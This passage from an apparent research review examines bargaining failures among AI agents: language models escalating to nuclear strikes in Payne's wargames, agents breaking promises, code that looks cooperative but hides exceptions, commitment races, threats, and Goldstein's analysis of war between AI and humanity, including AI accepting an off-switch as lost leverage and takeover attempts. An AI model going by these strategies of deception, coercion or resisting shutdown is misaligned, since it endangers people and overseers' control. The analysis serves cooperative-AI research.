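*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions Payne's decision to include the accident rule, the rule's design and his interpretation of it. Accidents in the game could only make an action more extreme, which pushed the results towards escalation.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text. They argue that writing on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve but much less about backing down or accepting defeat. They also object that games between language models reveal little about how humans would behave in a crisis. That objection matters less for predicting how later AI systems will behave.

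League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, based on their own games about two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when the experimenters told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose testing the two differences separately, with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario.

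Whether the result applies to later systems depends on why the models escalated. If they were imitating books on nuclear strategy, later systems trained differently might not behave the same way. If they escalated because they had been told to win, a more capable agent with the same objective would have the same reason to escalate. If the menu of options led them to escalate, the result is largely an artefact of the experiment.

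### Predicting opponents and reading their code

Payne's models also had to forecast each other's actions. On a scale that put full nuclear war at 1,000, Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. A 50-point margin is loose for conventional actions, which all lie between 0 and 100, and much stricter for nuclear ones.

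Some of the worst errors came when a deadline changed the opponent's incentives. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead launched several nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Gemini's prediction was reasonable, but it was based on turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

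An agent that could read its opponent's decision rule would not have to rely on past behaviour. In a code-reading game, each player submits a program, and each program sees the other's source code before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Clifton's agenda, for example, a program could cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two players who submit this program get −1 each. If one switches to a program that always defects, that player gets −2, so defecting is no longer an advantage. Theorists call such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium.

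Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have studied language models that write programs for games like these, in which programs can read each other's code. A program's commitment is real because the game runs the program exactly as submitted. But the commitment doesn't bind the model that wrote the program, since the model can submit a different one in the next game.

A model that does badly in such a game may have misread the other program or written a poor one itself. The identical-code rule above would fail between two cooperative programs that differed only in a variable name. A model might also write code that looks cooperative but contains an exception, and the outcome would then depend on whether its opponent noticed. An experimenter would therefore need to test how well models understand code separately from what they choose to write. Success would also be weak evidence that one AI system could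 inspect another, because a short program is far easier to read than a neural network with billions of parameters. To use this kind of transparency, an advanced system might have to hand the decision to a simpler program or find some other way to prove what it will do.

### What transfers, and which experiment is missing

Agents in the restaurant game break their announcements because an expensive order earns 3.8 more and breaking their word carries no penalty. As long as both conditions hold, more capable agents have the same reason to do it. They should also expect it of others, so losses like Llama's should become rarer. But they would still reach the same outcome as Claude and GPT-5.2, where everyone predicts the others correctly and earns 2 instead of 3. This finding is the most likely to transfer, but only to settings where agents still cannot make binding conditional commitments.

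Empty promises come from agents' limits and from missing information about their runtime, and they should become less common as agents improve. The errors over cancelled promises also come partly from a missing rule about who may cancel, so greater capability alone may not remove them. Classifying the escalation in Payne's games requires first separating its possible causes.

None of these experiments tests two agents that can bind themselves to incompatible demands. Clifton's territorial example would make a suitable game, with the added rule that two flexible agents split the territory 50–50. Against a flexible opponent, an agent gets 60 by binding itself to demand 60 and 50 by staying flexible. Against a bound opponent, it gets 35 by binding itself and 40 by staying flexible. Binding is the better choice only if the other agent is likely enough to stay flexible. In the symmetric equilibrium,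 each agent binds itself with probability 2/3, because both choices then earn 43.3 on average. Both agents bind themselves, and therefore fight, in about 44 percent of games.

Experimenters could run this game in two versions with the same wording. In one, "I will take 60 or fight" would be only a message, and the agent could still accept 40 later. In the other, software would enforce the demand, leaving the agent no later choice. A short quiz before play would check that the agents understood which version they were in. Further runs could vary whether an agent sees its opponent's commitment before making its own, whether it can make conditional commitments, and whether it can write instructions for a successor that plays in its place.

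If fights were common only in the enforced version and stayed common with newer models, the experiment would be good evidence that commitment causes conflict among agents that understand the game. If better models instead used conditional commitments to settle on 50–50, that would be evidence against extrapolating the failure to more advanced systems. Ordinary cooperation benchmarks would not distinguish these cases. Shi and colleagues note, for example, that a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and co-authors measures whether various mechanisms sustain cooperation, but not whether agents honour their stated commitments.

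Experimenters could make the stakes look more real by having the agents divide something their users need, such as a shared computing budget, and removing part of it whenever the agents fail to agree.

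## Which bargaining failures disappear when agents can commit and disclose?

Agents that fight over something they could have shared end up with less than an agreement would have given them. Sufficiently capable agents should notice this and make the agreement. This argument is the most serious objection to the continuity assumption, because it implies that conflict is a passing stage. Later agents that can make binding commitments and prove what they know would settle disputes that less capable agents fight over.

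### Why rational parties fight

Fearon (1995), a political scientist, raised the same problem about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, as in Clifton's example of the disputed territory. Fearon argued that several popular explanations of war don't show why the two sides fail to agree on such a settlement. Two of these explanations are that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, and that no world government exists to stop either side from attacking.

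The argument assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the stakes can be divided in any proportion. Fearon then identifies three ways rational parties could still end up at war. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, or the stakes may be indivisible.

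He finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation, because the parties can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Clifton describes a lottery in which two countries consult a war simulator that both trust, and whichever wins the simulated war gets the territory. Each country has the same chance of winning as in a real war but avoids the losses from fighting. The lottery works only if both countries can commit to accepting the result, because the loser has to give up the territory.

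### A war caused by private information

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. B would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war if it is strong and 30 − 10 = 20 if it is weak, so it accepts any offer at least that high.

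| | A's payoff if B is strong | A's payoff if B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A offers 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A offers 20 | 20 (war) | 80 | 50 |
| B proves its type, and A offers just enough | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Without proof, A does best by offering 20, which leads to war half the time. A more intelligent A with the same information would make the same offer.

A has no reason to believe B if B just says it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get 60 instead of 20. Fearon proves a version of this result for announcements that carry no penalty or risk in themselves. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Signals that demand more of the sender, such as mobilising troops, are easier to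 believe, but often only because they create a real risk of war.

If B can prove its type, A averages 60 and no war occurs. B may not need to provide proof in every case. If A offers slightly more than 60 to a B that proves it is strong, a strong B has a reason to provide proof, and A can infer that a B without proof is weak. Game theorists call this unravelling.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines which disputes end in fighting.

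In the example, A's offer of 20 leads to peace whenever B is weak. A run of peaceful deals between agents with private information is therefore weak evidence that they would avoid war in the next dispute.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Parties that know everything about each other may still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose whichever side attacks first has a 0.65 probability of winning a prize worth 100, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Attacking first then yields 55 on average. Each side will keep the peace only if its share is at least 55, and the two shares can total only 100. Both would do better with a guaranteed 50–50 split than with an even chance of attacking first, but without that guarantee, each would have a reason to attack after agreeing to the split.

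A shift in power can have a similar effect. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 in each of two years, and the winner of a war in the first year takes both prizes. B would win with probability 0.7 in the first year but only 0.1 in the second, because A is growing stronger. Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B. If B waits, it can get at most 100 in the first year. In the second, it would expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from war, so A would have no reason to offer it anything. B therefore attacks in the first year. Fearon points out that a declining state like B fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

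The parties can avoid both wars if they can bind themselves. If A could commit to giving B 70 in both years, B would get 140 instead of 130, and A would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests how advanced AI systems might do this. They could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, or let each other inspect copies of themselves to check what they have committed to.

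### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how code could make such commitments credible. A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read, which makes code-reading games possible.

In the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but this comparison holds the other player's move fixed. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, a player who switches to a different program causes the other player's program to defect, so neither gains by switching.

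This result assumes that the programs the players read are the ones that will run, that neither player can change their program after reading the other's, and that both players know the payoffs. It shows that cooperation can be stable, but doesn't show that players will reach it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by replacing only their own program.

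Requiring an exact copy is also impractical for agents from different developers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises later work on programs that cooperate if they can prove the other program will too, even if its code is different. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe a simpler program by Caspar Oesterheld. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what that program does against it.

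If the small probability is 5 percent, two such programs simulate each other through an average of 20 calls, until one call cooperates unconditionally. The call before it then cooperates in response, and so on back to the first. With the payoffs from Clifton's agenda, a program that always defects earns 0 in 5 percent of games and −2 in the rest, for an average of −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it would earn by cooperating.

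### Conditional commitments

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that in a two-player game, conditional commitments can support any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize that player's payoff.

Conditional commitments can be circular. An earlier version of the work, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each party's commitment depend on the other's commitment instead of the other's final action, and by requiring each commitment to specify a response to every commitment the other party could make.

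One example is a divorcing couple whose dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. If one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, the other spouse's lawyer becomes aggressive too.

The theorem assumes two players who have a finite set of actions, know each other's payoffs, and can make or decline to make binding commitments that each side can recognise. Even under these conditions, many outcomes are possible. In Clifton's territorial example, each side expects 35 from war, so conditional commitments could support any division from 35–65 to 65–35. The theorem does not determine which division the parties will choose, and they may still make incompatible commitments.

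An agreement can also harm outsiders. Kalai and colleagues note that when sellers promise to match any competitor's price, the monopoly price can become the best choice for all of them. More capable pricing agents could therefore use such commitments both to avoid price wars and to overcharge customers.

### Conditional disclosure

Commitment alone does not always solve the problem of private information. Suppose war in the example with strong and weak types costs each side only 5. A strong B will then accept no less than 65 to avoid war. If B cannot prove its type, a weak B can claim whatever a strong one would get, so any settlement that always avoids war must give each type at least 65. That leaves A with at most 35, less than the 45 it would average by always fighting. If B can prove its type, A can offer 65 to a strong B and 25 to a weak one, and keep 55 on average.

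But proof can expose a weakness. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, inspectors who assess a country's strength also discover its weak point, which their own country can then attack. In the original example, where the loss from war is 10, a strong B expects 60 from fighting. If proof of its strength led A to offer 70, but B then lost 15 to an attack on its weak point, B would be left with 55. A strong B would therefore refuse inspection, and A could no longer infer that a B without proof is weak.

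Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan could have made its plan for winning less likely to work by revealing it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this in theory with commitments that govern both an agent's actions and its disclosures. B reveals its strength and weak point only if A has committed to the agreed settlement, which includes not attacking the weak point. If A has made a different commitment, B discloses nothing and punishes A. With such commitments, the parties can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least what it could expect under punishment.

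The proof assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, cannot fake a disclosure, and can base their actions on a shared random signal. It also assumes that commitments are binding and that each party's commitment can depend on the others'. The parties do not need a mediator.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs could implement this scheme. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes their two-player program as very similar to Oesterheld's, with the agreed outcome in place of cooperation and the harshest available punishment in place of defection. The program again occasionally cooperates unconditionally, which prevents endless simulation but makes the program slightly exploitable. If it does so with a probability of 1 percent and the highest possible payoff is 100, a party can gain at most about 2 by deviating.

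Later agents that met all these conditions would avoid many failures of present agents. The diners in the restaurant game could bind themselves to order the cheap dish, and A and B could avoid war by proving their strength and committing to a settlement. But DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can meet.

### Can one AI system verify another?

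An agent that shares its code also has to prove that this code controls its behaviour, because it could otherwise show a cooperative program and run a different one. Sharing the code may also reveal private information before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but report only what both agents' commitments allow. The agents would need good reason to trust the box.

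Commitments may also be hidden among the parameters of a neural network. Agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated beforehand. Clifton adds that some facts may inherently take a lot of resources to verify. For example, the only way to learn how willing a complex AI civilisation is to fight might be to simulate its behaviour in many situations. Greater capability may not solve this, because it can make an agent both better at inspecting others and harder to inspect.

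Verification may also have to be very accurate. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing a commitment can eliminate the advantage of moving first. If the observer is already sure what the first mover has done, it will dismiss any surprising signal as an error, so the first mover cannot influence it by committing to something else. This would weaken both aggressive and cooperative commitments.

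### Who benefits from transparency?

In the original example, only A benefits when B can prove its type. B gets 60 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak, with or without proof. B's developer would therefore gain nothing by giving B this ability unless A committed to sharing the benefit.

Being able to disclose can even leave B worse off. Suppose A thinks B is strong with probability 0.8. Offering 60 now earns A 40, while offering 20 earns it only 32 on average, so A offers 60 and there is no war. If a strong B could and did prove its strength, A would infer that a B without proof was weak and offer it 20 instead of 60. B's average payoff would fall from 60 to 52. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) similarly finds that, in a broad class of games, being able to disclose evidence can leave a party worse off in some equilibria. A developer might therefore keep its system opaque to protect its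 bargaining position, and that opacity could lead to war in a later dispute where A thinks B is probably weak.

### When partial credibility makes threats worse

Clifton warns that a modest increase in credibility could make conflict more damaging by encouraging more threats. The threat example in Clifton's agenda shows how this could happen. If the target gives in, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, it loses 2 and the target loses 10.

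Suppose the threatener can bind itself, but the target can verify this only with probability *v*. If the target verifies the commitment, it gives in. Otherwise, it assumes the threatener is bluffing and refuses, so the threatener has to carry out the threat. The threatener's average payoff is 5*v* − 2(1 − *v*), or 7*v* − 2, so making a threat is profitable only if *v* is above about 0.29.

At *v* = 0.2, the threatener makes no threats. At *v* = 0.4, it makes threats and carries out 60 percent of them, with an average combined loss of 7.2 per threat. At *v* = 0.9, it carries out only 10 percent. With perfect verification, every target gives in and no threats are carried out, but the targets still lose 5 each time. Better verification could therefore increase the damage before reducing it, and early advanced systems may lack the abilities needed to reach the point where the damage falls.

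### Bargaining between AI and humanity

The case for peace through commitment and disclosure is weaker when one party is human. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between humanity and AI systems with human-level power and conflicting goals. Benchmark scores do not reveal who would win a war, there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AI, and neural networks are hard to interpret.

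Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty about the outcome does not by itself make the two sides disagree about their chances. But they may analyse the same evidence differently, and humans may be overconfident. If each side believes it has a 0.7 probability of winning a prize of 100, and each loses 10 by fighting, then each expects 60 from war and no division of the prize can give both that much. Sharing information may not be enough to resolve the disagreement. In Fearon's framework, fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so any disagreement that remained after full disclosure would come from limits in someone's reasoning. Improving the AI system's reasoning would not correct mistakes in the humans' reasoning.

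The commitment problem resembles the example with the two-year prize, with humanity as the declining side. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power as developers use more data and computing, and possibly through sudden jumps in ability or self-improvement. Some agreements would also shift power. For instance, an AI system that accepted an off-switch would have less bargaining power afterwards. The two sides might also struggle to agree on limits to a war, such as sparing cities, because AI systems may have no cities of their own.

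These arguments identify obstacles to a settlement but do not establish how likely war would be. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully, which would address disagreements about strength, and limiting how fast they grow, which would address the fear of a later, worse deal. Two AI systems might also be able to verify each other's code, which could help them reach a settlement. Human decision-making cannot be inspected in the same way, so success between AI systems would be weak evidence that AI and humanity could settle their disputes like this.

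## Which bargaining failures remain for highly capable agents?

Two agents that can prove their strength and commit to a settlement still have to choose one, and each can try to get the larger share by committing to demand it. If both do this before learning what the other has committed to, they may fight even though neither has misjudged the other's strength or broken a promise. Clifton argues that better credibility and disclosure do not solve this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others will commit to.

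### The demand game

Suppose A and B are dividing a resource worth 100. Without seeing the other's choice, each either commits to fighting unless it gets 60 or stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the resource evenly. If only one commits, the other accepts 40. If both commit, they fight and destroy the resource.

| | B demands 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0 each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
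| A stays flexible | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |

Suppose A thinks B will demand 60 with probability *q*. Demanding 60 then earns A an average of 60(1 − *q*), while staying flexible earns 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 10*q*. Demanding is better if *q* is below 0.2, so A may reasonably accept almost a one-in-five risk of getting nothing for the chance to gain an extra 10.

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent demands 60 and the other stays flexible, and each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it makes the demand. In the third, each demands 60 with probability 0.2, which leaves the other indifferent between demanding 60 and staying flexible. Both then demand 60 in 4 percent of games, and each earns 48 on average.

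Conflict is this rare only because it is so destructive. Making fights less destructive can increase the total damage, because agents are then less deterred from risking one. If a fight left each agent with *w* instead of 0, each would demand 60 with probability 10/(50 − *w*), as long as *w* was below 40. In Clifton's territorial example, where *w* is 35, the agents fight in 44 percent of games and together lose an average of 13.3 per game, compared with 4 when a fight destroys everything.

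The 4 percent figure also assumes that each agent knows exactly how likely the other is to demand 60. If both put that probability at 10 percent, both demand 60 and fight. At 30 percent, both stay flexible, though either could have gained by demanding 60. Better prediction changes these estimates but does not by itself make the demands compatible, because each agent's choice depends on what it thinks the other expects. Predicting better can even leave an agent worse off. If A can foresee B's commitment and will adapt to it, B has good reason to demand 60, and A gets 40.

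In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni attributes the clash between successors that each demand 60 percent to the delay before one side can verify the other's commitment. They could avoid this clash if each demanded 60 percent unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent that knows about this exception can exploit it by demanding 60 percent unconditionally, so an agent may leave the exception out.

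*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example of how bargaining can fail between programs that read each other's code. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their users, and each submits a program to bargain for it. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Suppose each assistant thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its own user's favourite slot but yields to any program that never yields. The best reply is then a program that never yields. If both assistants submit one, their users don't meet, even though either assistant could have written a more accommodating program.

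### Commitment races

If an agent can get a better deal by committing before its opponent does, it has a reason to commit as early as possible. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the best-known account of this problem, describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's earlier bad behaviour created the options they now face. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless that would invite too many more.

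Which agent commits "first" in this sense depends on what each has learned about the other when it settles on its policy, not on which acts earlier. If A works out that B will demand 60 and only then decides how to respond, A has in effect moved second, even if B will not act for years. An agent may therefore avoid thinking too much about its opponents before it commits, and so commit while it still understands the situation poorly.

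In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their modifications commit them to war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard ways to define a fair division, and they can differ a lot. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, each worth 1 to whoever uses it, but B can use at most 50. Neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so each receives two-thirds of it, or 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A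 insists on 66.7 and B on 50, their claims add up to 116.7, and each believes the other is demanding more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo does not predict that AI systems will usually end up like this, and holds the claims only weakly. One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, that some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain them less. Those differences are plausible, but an agent that can commit to a threat by changing its code could also commit to a treaty that way. The argument shows that early commitment is tempting, but not how often agents would use it to make demands.

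### Would capable agents avoid the race?

A capable agent could wait until it knows what its opponent has committed to. In the demand game, an agent that waits never fights, because it accepts 40 whenever its opponent has demanded 60. But an opponent that can see it waiting will demand 60, leaving it with 40. Committing blindly yields 60(1 − *q*), which is more than 40 if *q* is below one-third.

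Waiting to commit works better if the other agent can't see it, or if something forces both agents to wait. Kokotajlo points out that agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Clifton adds that when AI systems are first becoming very capable, building a more transparent successor might take time, and an agent that took this time might fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

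Another reply is that a capable agent would ignore hasty commitments, either by refusing to look at them or by acting as if they did not exist. If B knows that A will do this, B gains nothing by committing early. But A and B then have to choose without information about each other, as in the demand game, and both may still demand 60. And if B commits before learning that A ignores commitments, A's policy causes the fight it was meant to prevent.

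A more promising reply is that capable agents would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Clifton lists a proposal like this, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the possible remedies. An agent that considers 50 a fair share for its opponent could accept a demand for 60 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent would then average slightly less than 50, so it would do better to ask for 50. Unlike an agent that rejects every unfair offer, this one would still reach a deal most of the time.

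The policy should work well against an opponent that has not yet committed to a demand and will choose one based on the response it expects. Against an opponent already committed to demanding 60, it leads to a fight about one time in six, and the agent averages 33.3 instead of the 40 it would get by giving in. The policy also relies on both agents having similar standards of fairness. If each sincerely considers 60 its own fair share, each will think the other deserves 40 and accept a demand for 60 only about two-thirds of the time. Negotiations would then fail about a third of the time, which is better than certain war but still very bad.

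An agent may also benefit from adopting a self-serving standard of fairness before it meets an opponent that adjusts to it. Agents could then race to set standards instead of demands, and the outcome would depend on beliefs they form before they have much evidence about each other.

### Why agents make threats and carry them out

In Clifton's threat example, a threatener that can commit to carrying out its threats gains on average by making them if the target is more than about 29 percent likely to give in. If the target gives in half the time, making threats is a good policy for the threatener, even though it has to carry out half of them and both sides lose when it does.

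An agent has less to gain from making a threat if it cannot commit to carrying it out. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could safely refuse because no toddler can keep that commitment, but an AI system might be able to keep a similar one.

If no target ever gave in, and threateners knew this, an agent that cared only about consequences would have no reason to make threats for gain. Threats stop being profitable once fewer than 29 percent of targets give in, so not every target has to refuse. But a single target gains from refusing only if threateners can tell it apart from the others. Otherwise it receives as many threats as before and loses 10 each time, instead of the 5 it would lose by giving in. Refusing leaves it better off only if it reduces the number of threats it receives by more than half.

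An agent that can show its code to potential threateners might achieve this, so transparency may help targets as well as threateners. The policy can still fail against an agent that committed to carrying out its threats before it learned of the policy. One side is then committed to punishing refusal and the other to refusing, and these commitments are as incompatible as two demands for 60. The policy also doesn't protect against an agent that enjoys doing harm.

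The target also has to decide what counts as a threat. A seller that will walk away unless it gets 60 percent of the gains from a trade may be making an ordinary offer or trying to exploit the buyer. The target will turn down deals it should accept if its definition is too broad, and opponents can disguise threats as offers if the definition is too narrow.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents may make incompatible demands even if neither is trying to exploit the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement and illustrates it with a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

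Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin that both can see gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product of the three options. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle. If one developer trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help whoever is worse off, the agents choose different concerts and both get nothing.

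Agents can fail to coordinate even if each one's principle favours the other player. If the first player insists on Stravinsky because it is more equal, and the second insists on Bach because it has the higher total, they still fail to meet. Making agents less selfish would therefore not be enough to prevent these failures. Shared standards do rule out some demands, though. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where no principle that treats the players impartially would favour the second option.

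Researchers tested learning agents in a repeated version of the concert game and in a grid world where agents collect coins. One type of agent follows a policy that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes departures from that policy. If two such agents use different measures, each can mistake the other's attempt to cooperate for a departure and punish it. The agents had full information about each other's rewards, so private information does not explain the failures.

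Stastny and colleagues then tried "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one standard depending on how the other agent behaves. These agents cooperated significantly more often. But an agent that accepts more standards is easier to exploit, because an opponent can hold out for its preferred standard. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental and do not claim that adaptiveness can eliminate bargaining failure.

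Greater capability would help agents see what each standard implies and notice when they are following different ones, but it would not determine which standard two developers should choose. Language models trained on similar text might agree more often than the small networks in these experiments, but models that agree about ordinary cases could still disagree about unfamiliar ones, such as how to divide resources in space.

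### Preferences that make conflict less costly

The agents discussed so far care only about their own payoffs or about a fair outcome. Clifton also considers conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, which reduce how much an agent loses by fighting.

Suppose each side in the territorial example, where war is worth 35 to each, also counts every unit its rival receives as a loss of half a unit. War is then worth 35 − 17.5 = 17.5 to each side. A share of 45 is worth the same, because the rival's 55 counts as a loss of 27.5. Each side now needs at least 45 to accept peace, so the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 30 units to 10. If each side disliked its rival's gains as much as it valued its own, only an exact 50–50 split would be as good as war for both.

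A narrow range of acceptable settlements leaves less room for errors about the other side's strength and makes incompatible demands more likely. At the extreme, an unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything except its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to.

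Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to see no downside to conflict, but that training could make agents less averse to it. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its ranking by harming others, even if it also does somewhat worse itself. An agent that learns from human behaviour could also pick up biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. A more capable agent would not necessarily correct these preferences, because they are not reasoning errors, and it might act on them more effectively. Developers could reduce the risk by finding and changing training environments that reward spite.

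### Which failures have present counterparts?

Present systems have no good counterpart to incompatible binding demands or commitment races, because the agents in the experiments could not make binding commitments against a rival. Their threats and promises do not show which commitments they would make if they could not back out.

Disagreement over norms has closer counterparts in present systems. One example is the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained. Another is the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, which colluded far less with unfamiliar partners. Each program had learned a way to keep prices high, but its method did not fit well with its new partner's. Some of this drop in collusion may reflect unfamiliarity rather than conflict over who should get more.

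Under the transfer test, the cause of normative disagreement could persist in advanced systems that rival developers train separately. But better models of one another might let these systems adapt before they do any damage.

There is less evidence of spite. The aggression in Payne's nuclear games does not show that the models had learned to value harming others, because the zero-sum scoring gave them a reason to attack.

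### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that might make incompatible demands can agree in advance to make failure less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Parties can benefit from one without agreeing on a fair division, which makes it attractive when normative disagreement causes bargaining to fail.

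In one version, simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if their demands clash, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Like Clifton's lottery, this works only if both parties can commit to the result, but they use it only after bargaining has failed.

Another version is a surrogate goal, a harmless goal given to an agent so that threats are aimed at it instead of at what its principal values. Suppose a target gives in to half of all threats. With the numbers from Clifton's threat example, the threatener gains 1.5 and the target loses 7.5 per threat, on average. The target now builds a successor that strongly dislikes anyone simulating clouds and gives in to threats of cloud simulation as often as to the original threats.

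If simulating clouds lowers the threatener's payoff by 1.9 instead of 2, the threatener will prefer the new threat, which gives it an average payoff of 1.55. The target's principal now loses only 2.5 per threat. It still makes the same concessions, but the threats that are carried out no longer hurt it, because it does not care about simulated clouds.

This works only if the threatener believes the successor will respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it suspects that the successor secretly cares less about clouds, it will go back to threatening what the principal values. DiGiovanni suggests that the target could offset this risk by making the surrogate threat require even fewer resources from the threatener.

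### When would each party agree?

A change that would help everyone may still look risky to each party until the others accept it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this problem with programs that have a default way of bargaining but can renegotiate. If the defaults would lead to a bad outcome and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence over these values, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without using the device. They still fight, but the result is less catastrophic.

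DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent will be willing to use some form of renegotiation if it is certain that others will not punish it for this. Not punishing it means that, if the programs do not renegotiate, the others treat the agent exactly as they would have treated its default program. Being willing to renegotiate then never makes the agent worse off. The proof also assumes that an agent will choose renegotiation when it expects to do equally well either way.

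The agents may still want different improvements, which could recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each agent gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

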